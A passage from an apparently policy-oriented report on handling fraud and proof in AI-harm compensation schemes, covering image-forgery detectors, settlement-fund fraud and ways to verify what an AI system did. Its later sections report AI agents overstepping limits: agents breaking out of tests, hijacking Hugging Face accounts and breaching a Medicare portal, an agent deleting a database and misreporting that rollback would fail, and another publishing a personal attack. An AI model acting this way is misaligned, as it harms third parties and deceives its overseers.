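The 37% figure helps show how much an insurer can gain from using several detectors at once. If ten detectors each missed 60% of fakes and their mistakes were independent, eight or more would miss the same fake only about 17% of the time. To reach 37%, each would have to miss about 70%. So either the typical detector in the test was very poor, or the detectors tended to fail on the same images, in which case buying another detector adds much less than its own accuracy suggests. Cropping helped most of the specialised detectors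 catch fakes but made most general-purpose AI models worse at it, so a claims handler could get a different answer by trimming the edge of a picture.

A detector trained on half a million pictures of bumpers may do better on insurance photographs of bumpers than detectors have done on news images. Insurers' experience with detection tools is mixed. Asked about their main difficulties, 38% of Verisk's respondents said the tools miss too many fraudulent submissions, and 35% said they produce too many false positives.

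### Checking beyond the file

An insurer can also look for the same picture in other claims. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, and searches for close matches. The hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. This works well for catching luggage photographs copied from the internet, or one damaged car shown with two different number plates, and it works better when insurers pool their files. Verisk's *Beyond the Image* (2026), a sales document, shows reused media in claims from Massachusetts, Florida, Illinois and New Jersey over about six months.

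Sharing between insurers is still patchy. In Verisk's survey, only 27% of insurance staff thought the industry's sharing of suspicious media was strong and highly effective. Privacy is one obstacle. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* combines perceptual hashes with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Insurers could perhaps use this method to compare claims without showing each other their customers' photographs. But matching images only catches reuse. A gang that once sent the same photograph of a wrecked car to four insurers can now generate a different car for each, although the claims may still share a bank account, telephone number or device.

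Some insurers require claimants to photograph the damage through the insurer's app, which doesn't accept pictures from the phone's gallery. The app can also record the time and place and ask for several angles. This stops casual fraud with an already edited picture, but not someone who photographs a picture on a screen or tampers with the phone so that the app receives a prepared image instead of the camera's. Both methods leave traces, but the insurer then has to rely on detectors to find them.

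Fabricated evidence is harder to prepare for a live video call. Debevoise describes an adjuster who directs the claimant to pan, zoom in and show particular features. Someone with one good fake image of a cracked table would have to show the table's underside if asked. The same briefing suggests placing an object of known size next to the damage and making more visits in person. All of these checks require the damage to still be there. A family that has mopped up after a flood and thrown out the carpet has no damage left to film, even though cleaning up was sensible and some policies require it.

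Another approach is to mark genuine files with provenance data instead of trying to recognise fakes. A camera that supports this adds a digital signature when it takes a picture. The signature depends on a secret key inside the camera and on the exact contents of the file, so any later change invalidates it unless the editing program records the change and signs it too. With a valid signature, the insurer knows which kind of device produced the file and what has happened to it since, but not whether the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged accident or of a screen. Anyone who extracts the key from a camera can also add valid signatures to fabricated files.

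The bigger limitation for now is that many phones don't sign their pictures, and many apps remove the signature when they pass a picture on. An insurer that treated unsigned photographs as suspect would mostly be suspecting people with older phones. The sensible use of provenance data at present is to pay claims with signed photographs sooner and put the others through the usual checks.

Physical inspection is the strongest of these checks against an invented object, and one of the most expensive. An audit cost the European motor insurer roughly €280, so inspecting a £200 claim makes little sense. An inspection also shows only that the damage exists. In one case that Aviva describes, fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and made inflated claims worth £470,000 for injuries and hire cars. The cars had really collided, so an inspection might well have supported the claims. Video evidence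 defeated them by showing that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene, and two sisters were convicted of conspiracy to defraud. Admiral similarly rejected injury claims from a driver and the driver's mother after dashcam footage showed nobody in their car.

Recordings from someone other than the claimant are some of the best evidence an insurer can get, but they are only useful if people believe them. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that investigator Sarah Durkin is worried that people are dismissing real footage as fake. Such doubt could protect dishonest claimants even if they never use generative AI themselves.

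### What it means when a detector flags a claim

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files, which is better than the tests above suggest. A scheme receives 10,000 claims with one photograph each. The table shows the results if 2% of the claims are fake, as might happen at an insurer that knows its customers, and if 90% are fake, as might happen at a settlement fund that gangs have flooded with claims through an open web form.

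| | 2% of claims are fake | 90% of claims are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake claims | 200 | 9,000 |
| Fake claims flagged | 190 | 8,550 |
| Genuine claims | 9,800 | 1,000 |
| Genuine claims flagged | 490 | 50 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fake | 28% | 99.4% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are fake | 0.1% | 32% |

At the insurer, 490 of the 680 claims the detector flags are genuine. This happens even though the detector is working properly, because genuine claims outnumber fake ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the genuine claims produces more flags than a high success rate on the fakes. At the flooded fund, the same detector is right about nearly every claim it flags, but nearly a third of the claims it clears are fake.

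In both cases, an honest claimant has a one in twenty chance of being wrongly flagged. A manager at the insurer who investigates the flagged claims will soon notice that most are genuine and tell the staff to be careful. A manager at the fund may see 171 fakes for every genuine claim, conclude that a flag proves fraud, and refuse every flagged claim. The 50 honest claimants refused this way are then very unlikely to have their claims reviewed again.

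Real claims also contain more than one file. If a genuine claim comes with ten photographs, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each, there is a 40% chance that it flags at least one. Asking for several angles helps guard against fakes, but if a scheme treats any single flag as suspicious, it will also suspect more honest claimants. In practice the errors won't be independent, and will fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those whose phones sharpen every picture automatically or who brightened a photograph to show the damage. That kind of adjustment is usually harmless on its own, and 52% of consumers in Verisk's survey thought it was acceptable.

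A detector's flag is more useful when combined with a different kind of evidence. In the earlier example of warning signs, a vague description appeared in 40% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. If that sign is independent of the detector, it will appear in 76 fake and 49 honest claims among the 680 flagged, so about 61% of the flagged claims with vague descriptions are fake. A second image detector would help far less if it fails on the same pictures as the first.

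This affects which claims are worth auditing. Auditing all 680 flagged claims at €280 each costs about €190,000, or roughly €1,000 per fake, even if the audits catch every fake. Auditing only the 125 that also have a vague description costs about €460 per fake, but lets through the other 114 fakes that the detector flagged. The insurer should audit all 680 if the claims are for €20,000 each, but only the 125 if they are for €700 each.

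It should not refuse a claim because of the flag alone in either case. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting in ways that delay or wrongly deny legitimate claims. When Verisk asked consumers about their concerns, 36% chose a legitimate claim being denied because somebody had mistakenly flagged the photographs, second only to higher premiums. Yet 45% of the insurance staff surveyed expected stricter documentation or proof-of-loss requirements within three to five years.

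Insurers would do better to respond to a flag with a check that doesn't depend on the claimant's files. For the family with the burst pipe, an adjuster could phone the plumber and ask the family to show the stained plaster behind the sofa on a ten-minute video call. The calls would settle whether there had been a flood, but they wouldn't show whether the AI system had switched the heating off.

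## Mass false claims on settlement funds

Some compensation schemes receive too many claims for an adjuster to phone each claimant. The administrator of an American settlement over Evenflo's children's booster seats received 733,298 claims by the November 2025 deadline, according to *Evenflo Booster Seat Settlement Payments* (Levine, 2026). It rejected about 90% of them because they showed signs of fraud. Class action settlements like this one are probably the best guide to what would happen if an AI harm fund let anyone claim through a website.

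### How a settlement fund pays

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Here, parents accused Evenflo of misleading them about how well its "Big Kid" seat protected children in side-on crashes. Evenflo denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $3.5 million. People who bought the seat between 2008 and 2022 were in the class and could file a claim.

The claims administrator sends a notice to every class member it has an address for, and advertises to reach the others. People then claim on a web form, the administrator rejects the claims it considers false, and a judge decides whether the settlement is fair. After lawyers' fees and other costs, the administrator usually divides the rest equally. Evenflo's fund paid the same amount for each seat, up to two per claimant.

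Few parents keep a receipt for a booster seat for ten years, so many settlements of this kind don't ask for one. In other settlements, claimants never bought anything. According to the GameSpot settlement website, anyone who visited the video game site in California between January 2023 and December 2025 could claim an equal share of a fund over online trackers. Top Class Actions, a website that publicises open settlements, warned readers that they would be claiming under penalty of perjury. That may deter people who use their own names, but not someone who uses software to file thousands of claims under invented names.

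Levine estimates that the Evenflo fund would pay at least $22 a seat. Someone who filed one false claim for two seats would make $44. If software files 10,000 such claims and the administrator rejects 99% of them, the other 100 still bring in $4,400, and filing all 10,000 costs almost nothing.

Collecting the money has also become easier. Evenflo claimants could choose an Amazon gift card, a prepaid virtual card or a payment app. Digital payments help honest claimants get their money. Digital Disbursements' *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025) reports that 98% of digital payments succeed, while people cash only 77% of the paper cheques they claim. But digital payments also help fraudsters, who no longer need postal addresses to receive thousands of cheques.

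### Who loses

When a settlement fund is fixed, false claims reduce what other claimants receive. One false claim for $44 costs each of the Evenflo fund's 75,785 accepted claimants less than a tenth of a cent, so none of them has a reason to look for it. But many false claims together can take nearly all of the fund. Paying all 733,298 claims would have cut the Evenflo payment from about $22 a seat to $2.27, on Levine's assumptions of 1.5 seats per claim and $2.5 million left after costs.

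The defendant has little reason to look for fraud either, because it owes the same $3.5 million whoever receives it. A large number of claims can also make a settlement look successful, since judges take a high claim rate as a sign that the class approves. Lewis (2026) writes in *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* that the first batch of claims may come entirely from apps and other intermediaries, before real class members have received their notices. Lewis works for Kroll, a settlement administrator that sells a remedy for this problem.

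Other settlements have no fixed total, and the company pays every valid claim. The company then bears the cost of fraud, which gives it a good reason to check claims, but it also saves money whenever it rejects an honest claimant. Evenflo's settlement was partly like this, because claimants received a $25 product credit for each seat as well as cash. If those credits didn't come out of the fund, accepting the rejected claims could have cost Evenflo up to about $25 million in credits, although fraudsters are probably less interested in booster seats than in cash.

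### What administrators rejected

Evenflo's administrator, Epiq, treated claims differently depending on whether it already knew of the claimant.

| Who claimed, and how | Claims | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People who were sent a notice or matched its records | 34,731 | 34,731 |
| Other people, on paper | 622 | 622 |
| Other people, online | 697,945 | 40,432 |

Epiq accepted an online claim from a stranger only if the claim showed fewer than three signs of fraud. Levine doesn't list those signs, but says administrators commonly look for many claims from one internet address, disposable email addresses, implausible households and patterns that suggest a bot.

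These figures don't show how often Epiq was wrong, but even small error rates would mean thousands of wrong decisions. If 2% of the 657,513 rejected claims were genuine, Epiq turned away about 13,000 parents, or about a quarter of the honest people who claimed online without a notice. If its screening caught 97% of the false claims, it accepted about 20,000 false ones, which would be half of the online claims it accepted from people without a notice. An administrator could estimate how many genuine claims it rejected by contacting a random 1,000 of the people it turned away and asking for evidence, such as a photograph of the seat.

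Judge James Donato raised concerns about mass fraud in a settlement over allegations that YouTube had unlawfully collected users' biometric data, such as face scans. Lawyers for the class said they had received over 15 times as many claims as the class had members, according to Daily Journal's *Judge flags mass fraud concerns in YouTube biometric data settlement* (2026). Even if every member had claimed once, at least 14 of every 15 claims would have been false or duplicates. If only a tenth of the members had claimed, at least 149 of every 150 would have been. Donato also questioned whether the administrators had excluded legitimate class members when they rejected hundreds of thousands of claims.

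Donato approved the $6 million deal on the same day, 8 January 2026. Eslinger (2026), in *'Outrageous' Bogus Claims In YouTube Privacy Deal Irk Judge*, reports that Donato asked the lawyers for information about the organisations behind the fake claims and vowed to refer those organisations to federal prosecutors. Prosecution could deter organised groups better than rejecting their claims does, but many groups may be beyond prosecutors' reach, since Digital Disbursements reports suspicious claims from around the world.

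23andMe, the DNA testing firm, was better placed to detect false claims because it knew who its customers were. People were claiming compensation from its bankruptcy estate for a 2023 data breach. In November 2025 a judge let the estate remove about 157,000 claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Approved to Expunge 157,000 Suspicious Bankruptcy Claims* (2025). The estate's advisers had flagged claims that had no connection to a known customer, contained suspicious descriptions or came from suspicious email domains. The first ground is by far the strongest, because a fraudster can rewrite a description or switch email providers but can't add a name to 23andMe's old customer records.

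### Tens of millions of suspect claims

Digital Disbursements, a settlement payment company owned by Western Alliance Bank, has published the largest set of figures on suspect claims. It also sells fraud screening, so it benefits if courts think fraud is common and screening works.

| Year | Suspect claims submitted | Attempts its screening blocked | New settlements it took on |
|---|---|---|---|
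| 2021 | 421,584 | Screening not yet in use | 80 |
| 2022 | 1,970,381 | Screening not yet in use | 175 |
| 2023 | 80,879,604 | 26,048,580 | 323 |
| 2024 | 48,348,541 | 723,251,909 | 558 |

Fraudulent claims that reached an administrator fell in 2024, which the company calls the first recorded decline in fraudulent claims. But the total including blocked attempts rose from about 107 million in 2023 to 772 million in 2024. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the screening only began in June 2023 and was in nearly every case by 2024. A bot that retries a blocked form 50 times may also count as 50 attempts. Between 2021 and 2023, suspect claims rose 192-fold, partly because the company itself grew. Per new settlement, they rose about 48-fold.

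Generative AI may not explain the jump in 2023, because ordinary software could fill in these forms long before ChatGPT. According to ClaimScore, a screening firm whose analysis is in the same report, 67% of the fraud it identified in 2024 used entirely fictitious people. Another 26% mixed real and invented details, and 7% came from people who filed repeatedly under variations of their own details. None of these claims needed a convincing photograph or document, because the forms didn't ask for one.

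Fraudsters have also adapted to the screening. Administrators learned to suspect foreign or recently created email domains, so many fraudsters moved to Hotmail and Outlook, which are old, American and easy to open accounts with in bulk. Claims from those two domains rose from about 63,000 in 2021 to 52.7 million in 2023, then fell to 20.2 million. Digital Disbursements warns against rejecting all such claims, because some honest claimants still use these addresses.

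A shared internet address is a weak sign of fraud for the same reason. Lewis describes apps that search people's email or bank accounts for settlements they might qualify for, then file claims on their behalf for a fee. The administrator receives many identical forms from a few devices, which looks like the work of a bot, although many of the claimants are real and eligible. Some fraudsters hide among them by signing up to the same apps.

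### A settlement with a list

The $1.5 billion copyright settlement between Anthropic and authors offers about $3,000 per book, over a hundred times what Evenflo's fund offered per seat. The larger payment should make it a far better target for false claims, but claimants can't make up a book because only the 482,460 titles on the settlement's Works List qualify.

The list covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Each book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent. It also had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions come from copyright law. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, only timely registration entitles an owner to damages that a court sets without proof of the actual loss.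 The conditions are also useful against fraud, because the parties could check them all in existing records. The judge made the parties finish the list by 15 September 2025, before the claim form went online.

To find the owners, the administrator then gathered addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and targeted web searches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Its notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books. By 16 April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. The Authors Guild puts the typical claim rate in class actions at around 10%.

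The two rates measure different things. The 91.3% is a share of books, and a book counts as claimed if its publisher filed, even if its author never heard of the settlement. People are also more likely to file a claim for $3,000 than for $22. But bots couldn't have inflated the 91.3% much, because each book counts once however many people claim it.

The order puts the administrator's costs at about $15 million, which is 1% of the fund, or about $31 per listed book. Spending $31 to check who owns a $3,000 award is easy to justify, but $31 per Evenflo claim would have been more than the seat was worth to the claimant. Much of the cost of a list is also fixed, so a list suits large payments better than small ones.

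Fraudsters can still claim for a real book that isn't theirs. The list is searchable online, and the Authors Guild told members who hadn't yet received a notice that they could file without the unique ID printed on it. *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, from the writers' watchdog blog Writer Beware, mentions an author who found that a stranger, apparently a scammer, had claimed 100% of several titles. Readers reported similar cases in the comments. Nobody knows how many there are, but a false claim on a listed book could take hundreds or thousands of dollars from one victim, rather than a fraction of a cent from each of 75,785.

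### When claimants can see each other's claims

In early September 2026, the administrator of the Anthropic copyright settlement sent every claimant a notice with a link to a portal. Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) explains that claimants can see there who else has claimed each book and what percentage they want. Anyone who disagrees can enter a different percentage and upload evidence, such as a contract or a letter from the publisher returning the rights. Claimants have 60 days, extended from 30, to settle a dispute among themselves. If they don't, the administrator tries to mediate, and if that fails, a court-appointed special master makes a final decision.

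For most trade and university press books, the default is an even split between author and publisher. An author whose publisher has returned the rights should generally receive everything. When the portal opened, many authors found that publishers had claimed half or all of the money for books whose rights they had returned, or all of the money for books still in print. Authors' reports to Writer Beware named about 50 publishers and imprints, and one author had 16 such books.

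Most explanations so far point to error rather than fraud. Kensington's chief executive said there had been a "misunderstanding" about how to fill in the form for claiming many books at once. The administrator told affected authors that some publishers had meant to choose the default and that it was correcting the claims. Authors also found literary agencies claiming a share, although agents don't own the rights. Several agencies replied that they had never filed a claim, and one agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the payment clause in old contracts.

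These claims would have passed checks for the usual signs of fraud because they came from real companies with established email addresses and concerned real books that those companies had published. Authors caught them within days because they knew who owned the rights. A scheme for AI harm could similarly rely on claimants to spot each other's false claims when two parties claim for the same loss, such as a firm and its software supplier after an AI agent deletes their shared database.

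The portal flags a book when the claims conflict, so a wrong claim can pass if the shares add up to 100%. For example, an author might forget that the rights have reverted and claim only the default half. If the former publisher claims the other half, the portal doesn't flag the book. Writer Beware found wrong claims on a page that listed no disagreements, and advises authors to open every entry. If the author is dead and the heirs haven't filed a claim, there may be nobody to check the entries.

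A dispute also costs an author much more per book than it costs a publisher. About a quarter of the class wrote educational books, which have no default split. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports on a letter in which the head of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge that publishers were in many cases claiming 85% to 95% of the award. According to the Authors Guild, many of these publishers argue that the royalty rate should apply, so an author on a 10% royalty would get 10%. Some contracts may support this. But an author who thinks half is right would be arguing over $1,200, and according to the letter, a lawyer would probably cost more than that. A publisher with a thousand such books has $1.2 million at stake and can use one lawyer for all of them.

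The process has been slow even when nobody disagrees. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained in October that the portal still showed seven books as disputed after author and publisher had entered the same split. Corrections needed manual review, but the administrator hadn't told claimants this at the start, so some authors entered the same correction repeatedly. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing from the same month in which the two sides asked to add more explanations to the settlement website because class members kept asking how the process worked.

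The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. The first instalment was about 70% of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, and $2,203.56 per book, according to the Authors Guild. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that money had reached authors by 26 November. Anthropic must pay the rest into the fund within 30 days of its stock market listing on 19 November, which means by about 19 December. Disputed books must wait for a later round. The Authors Guild expects payment in December if the dispute is a simple error or is only between publishers.

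Holding back the whole payment during a dispute is unnecessarily harsh. If an author claims 100% and the publisher claims 50%, both accept that the author should get at least half. The administrator could pay that half at once and hold only the rest. Otherwise, a publisher with a weak claim can delay the author's entire payment, and some authors will give up part of what they are owed to get paid sooner.

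### People the list leaves out

The authors who sued Anthropic accused it of downloading more than seven million books, according to Faisal, and the list contains about 7% of that number. Many of the rest may be duplicates, but the list also leaves out books that Anthropic downloaded and nobody registered in time, even though their authors suffered the same copying. In some cases, the publisher had promised to register the book and didn't. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost this way, and writers' organisations have asked other publishers to set aside part of their payouts for excluded authors.

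Several people asked the court to add their books, but it refused because only listed works are in the class. The settlement doesn't cover unlisted books, so their owners can still sue Anthropic, though an author with one unregistered book is unlikely to find that worthwhile.

These exclusions don't appear in any count of rejected claims, because someone who isn't on the list usually doesn't file a claim. A fund with a strict list can therefore report little fraud and few refusals while paying only a small fraction of the people harmed. The Evenflo settlement instead risked paying false claims. More than half of the people it accepted had no notice and no match in its records, so a strict list would have excluded them.

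Some settlements pay people from a list and add a claims process for those the payments don't reach. In a settlement over Google's app store, Google Play, the company's account records determine who gets paid, and the money goes to the email address or phone number on the account. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says there will be a supplemental claims process for people who have lost access to that address or number, or who expected a payment and didn't get one.

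### Which AI harms could have a list

A company can list the people affected when its own records identify them. If hackers steal users' conversations from an AI company, for example, the company knows which accounts the conversations came from. It should still send each user a code through their account rather than just match names and email addresses, because the hackers also have those details and could claim in the users' place.

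Automated decisions are another good candidate for contacting people directly. Suppose a lender finds that a faulty AI model wrongly rejected 40,000 loan applications. It has each applicant's name, the date and the score, so the fund can write to all of them without waiting for claims. The same would work for subscribers who were charged for an AI feature that never worked, or tenants whom a screening tool confused with someone else.

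Somebody independent should check how the company makes the list, because a company that pays per person saves money with every omission.

For other harms, the records show who used the AI system but not whom it hurt. A chatbot's maker can use a list of its ten million users to reject claims from people who never had an account, but not from users who falsely claim to have had a breakdown. People who used the chatbot without logging in may be missing from the list, like most of GameSpot's visitors. The list also wouldn't include victims of someone else's use, such as a woman whose face a stranger put into a fake sexual image, or a company whose server was damaged by somebody else's agent.

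Requiring individual evidence at least discourages bots. In mass torts, many people claim for individual injuries, such as from the same drug, and usually have to document them. In 2024, Digital Disbursements' screening blocked 723 million attempts on class actions but only about 51,000 on mass torts, or about 1.7 million per new class action settlement and 390 per new mass tort settlement. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in fraud, because false mass tort claims often enter earlier, when advertisers recruit clients for law firms. But it suggests that a fund for serious psychological harm would face far fewer automated claims if it asked for medical records than a fund offering $20 to anyone misled by a chatbot.

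When the people harmed can be listed, the fund should pay those on the list with as little paperwork as possible and ask for more proof from everyone else. Evenflo's administrator received 95% of its claims from people it had not notified, and an AI fund should expect bots to concentrate among unlisted claimants too. The lender's fund could send 40,000 payments automatically, then ask anyone it had missed for the rejection letter or the application number. If 1,500 real applicants and 300,000 bots file claims this way, most of the bots will fail to provide a valid application number, which the lender can check in seconds.

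## Proving what an AI system did

The lender could check an application number in seconds because it had kept a record of each decision. Many people harmed by AI have only text that appeared on a screen, or a loss they believe an agent caused. A scheme has to decide whether the AI system produced that output or took that action, whether it did so for this claimant, and whether the claimant provoked it. The company that runs the system usually has the best evidence, but it may not want to share it, and it may not know what its agents have done.

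### Why a screenshot proves little

Anyone can open a chatbot's answer in a web browser, use the browser's developer tools to type different words in its place, and take a screenshot. This takes less than a minute and doesn't need AI. The fonts and layout are genuine because the browser displayed the altered page, so the screenshot has almost no signs of editing for an image detector to find.

An unaltered screenshot can mislead too. A chatbot's answer depends on everything the model received, and the screen shows only part of that. The user may have told the chatbot an hour earlier to play a villain, or saved a standing instruction to answer medical questions wrongly. The business that offers the chatbot usually adds instructions that users never see, and the chatbot may have drawn on web pages or notes from past conversations. Some providers let users share a link to a copy of a conversation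 on the provider's own website. This copy is harder to forge than a screenshot, but it may leave out the same context.

Asking a chatbot the same question again doesn't prove what it told a claimant, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose that one gives a dangerous answer to a common medical question once in every 200 tries. If 100,000 people ask, about 500 of them get the dangerous answer. A claims handler who asks the question 100 times still has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. So failing to reproduce the answer doesn't refute a claim. If 2,000 people claim, reproducing the answer shows that the chatbot could have given it to any of them, but not which of them received it, and only about 500 people did.

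The model may also have changed since the harm. To reproduce the original run as closely as possible, the provider needs the old model, the full input and the random settings. Even then, small differences in how its computers group and round their calculations can change one word of the output, which can change everything after it.

An agent's explanation of what it did is a new output, and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. For example, the Replit agent's output stated that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. So even if an agent's output includes a confession that it deleted a database, the claims handler still needs a record of the deletion.

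Repeat tests are more useful for a whole fund than for a single claim. If about 100,000 people asked the question and the old model gave the dangerous answer once in 200 tries, the fund should expect at most about 500 genuine claims. If it receives 2,000, most are false or mistaken, but the fund needs other evidence to find out which.

### Who holds better evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could falsify it | What it leaves open |
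|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The claimant | Anyone | Whether the AI system produced the text |
| Provider's interaction log | The company that runs the model or agent | The provider | What happened outside the system |
| Deploying firm's log | The business that offers the chatbot or uses the agent | That business | What the provider's system did with the request |
| Signed transcript | The user | The provider, or someone who has stolen its signing key | Any context that the signature doesn't cover |
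| Cryptographic proof of a web session | The claimant | The claimant and the notary, if they collude | Whether the website's own records are right |
| Log fingerprints held in escrow | An independent body | The provider, if it logs a false entry from the start | The text, if the provider has deleted it |

A good log from the provider contains the account, the time, the model version, the full input (including hidden instructions), the output, and every command an agent sent to other software. The deploying firm's log may show what the firm told the chatbot to say and which of the firm's documents the chatbot consulted. If an airline's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, for example, the airline's log could show whether the mistake came from an outdated page on its website.

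Agents that run for weeks leave more scattered records. Yao discusses an agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the agent's code contribution was rejected. Yao expects the evidence to include configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, publication times and records of which model was running. Forging all of this would require making records at several companies agree, but an honest victim would have to persuade those companies to hand the records over.

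#### Signed transcripts

A provider could give users better evidence by signing their transcripts, much as some cameras sign photographs. The signature would cover the exact text, the time, the account and the model version, so anyone could check that none of these had been changed. The user would keep the transcript and the signature. If each signature also covered the previous one, the user couldn't leave out earlier messages without being detected.

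A user can't forge a provider's signature on a transcript without the provider's secret key. The provider can sign anything, but it has no reason to invent a transcript that makes its product look dangerous. A signed transcript is therefore strong evidence against the provider and much weaker evidence in its favour. Providers may be reluctant to give this evidence to people who might sue them, although signatures would also help them disown fake screenshots.

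#### Session proofs

A claimant can prove what a website displayed even if the site's owner won't help, but an ordinary secure connection isn't enough. The browser and the website share the same secret keys, so a user could use those keys to forge a reply from the website.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by splitting the user's side of the keys between the user and a second computer, called the notary. The two have to do the calculations together, so the user can't make up a reply, and the notary doesn't see the conversation. Afterwards the user can reveal chosen parts, such as one answer and its date, and prove that they came from the website. Several similar protocols exist.

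A claimant can do this after the harm if the old conversation is still in their account, by opening it and proving what the page contains now. The insurer should act as the notary, because a claimant could collude with a notary they chose. The insurer should also ask for the whole conversation, because a claimant who reveals only part of it could hide the message that provoked the answer.

#### Log escrow

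A provider could also deposit a copy of its logs with an independent body, which would stop it from altering or deleting them after a claim. But this would create a second large store of private conversations that hackers could steal.

It is safer to deposit only fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a single character of the text. Every hour, the provider would combine the fingerprints of all its new log entries into one code and send that to the independent body. The provider would add random characters to each entry before fingerprinting it, so that nobody could identify a short message by guessing. In a dispute, the provider would produce the relevant entry, and the independent body would check it against that hour's code.

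The provider could still log something false initially, but it wouldn't yet know which of its millions of conversations would lead to a claim. It could also delete an entry later. If the user's app had received a receipt for each conversation, the user could prove that the deleted entry had existed, but not what it contained unless they had kept a copy.

### The boiler firm's missing records

The boiler firm's insurer can do most of its checking without cryptography, by comparing two companies' records. The hosting company knows when somebody deleted the customer records, how many they deleted, and which login or access token (a digital key that lets software in) they used. The agent's maker knows which commands the agent sent.

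| Hosting company's record | Agent maker's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at 18:47 on Friday, with the agent's token | Deletion command at 18:47 | The agent deleted the records |
| Deletion at 10:20 on Saturday, with an employee's login | No command at that time | An employee deleted them |
| Deletion at 18:47 on Friday, with the agent's token | No deletion command | Somebody else used the token, or the log is incomplete |
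| No deletion | Deletion command at 18:47 | The command failed, and the firm may still have its records |
| Deletion at 18:47 on Friday, with the agent's token | Deletion command at 18:47, after two weeks of similar requests on a copy of the database | The firm may have provoked the deletion |

If the two records agree, the insurer can be fairly confident in them, because the hosting company would rather blame the agent, and the agent's maker would rather blame the host or the customer. The hardest case is when the agent's token was used but its maker has no record of a matching command. The insurer could ask the host which internet address the command came from. An address in the firm's own office would suggest that an employee used the token, unless the agent was running on an office computer.

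If the hosting company ignores the insurer's emails, the office manager can open the account's activity page and make a session proof of it. Giving the claims handler a temporary read-only login would be easier and work nearly as well.

When a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no outside company has a log of what the agent did, so the claimant controls all the evidence except the host's. An insurer could require such firms, as a condition of coverage, to send a copy of the agent's commands to an outside service.

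These records identify an account or a token, but not the person using it. This matters little for the boiler firm, whose employees all work for the policyholder, but it matters more for a fund that pays people whom a chatbot has distressed. Somebody could buy an account that contains a real and disturbing conversation, then claim to be the person who had it. The fund should therefore check that the claimant's name, payments and devices were connected with the account before the conversation took place.

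### When the provider doesn't know

During an internal test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) describes the delay before OpenAI understood what had happened. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

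Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Researchers who reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

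A provider's denial is very weak evidence until the provider has searched its logs. If Hugging Face had filed a claim in the first few days and the scheme had asked OpenAI about it, OpenAI could have honestly replied that it knew of no such incident. The scheme might then have refused a genuine claim.

A case in Australia took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services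 Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later.

Fifty-four days passed before OpenAI is known to have found the breach, and another 29 before it told the victim, Services Australia. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) covers the prime minister's complaint about the delay. Services Australia couldn't have claimed compensation during those 83 days because it didn't know about the breach. Many smaller organisations keep their server logs for only a month or two, so they would have had nothing left to compare with OpenAI's account.

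A victim in this position also depends on the provider to learn how much harm the agent did. OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records. It offered supporting evidence. Such an offer is valuable, but a company that may have to pay for a breach has an interest in describing it as minor, so the victim should check the description against its own logs if it still has them.

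Announcing a breach can also attract false claims. Porcaro notes that OpenAI disclosed breaches of several more public services after the Hugging Face incident. Once people know that a company's agents have attacked unknown victims, a firm whose server crashed in the same month can plausibly blame those agents. A scheme can guard against this by asking claimants to submit their server logs before the provider publishes the exact times and internet addresses of the attacks. A real victim's logs will match the provider's, while a false claimant would have to guess the times and addresses.

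### Making missing logs count against the provider

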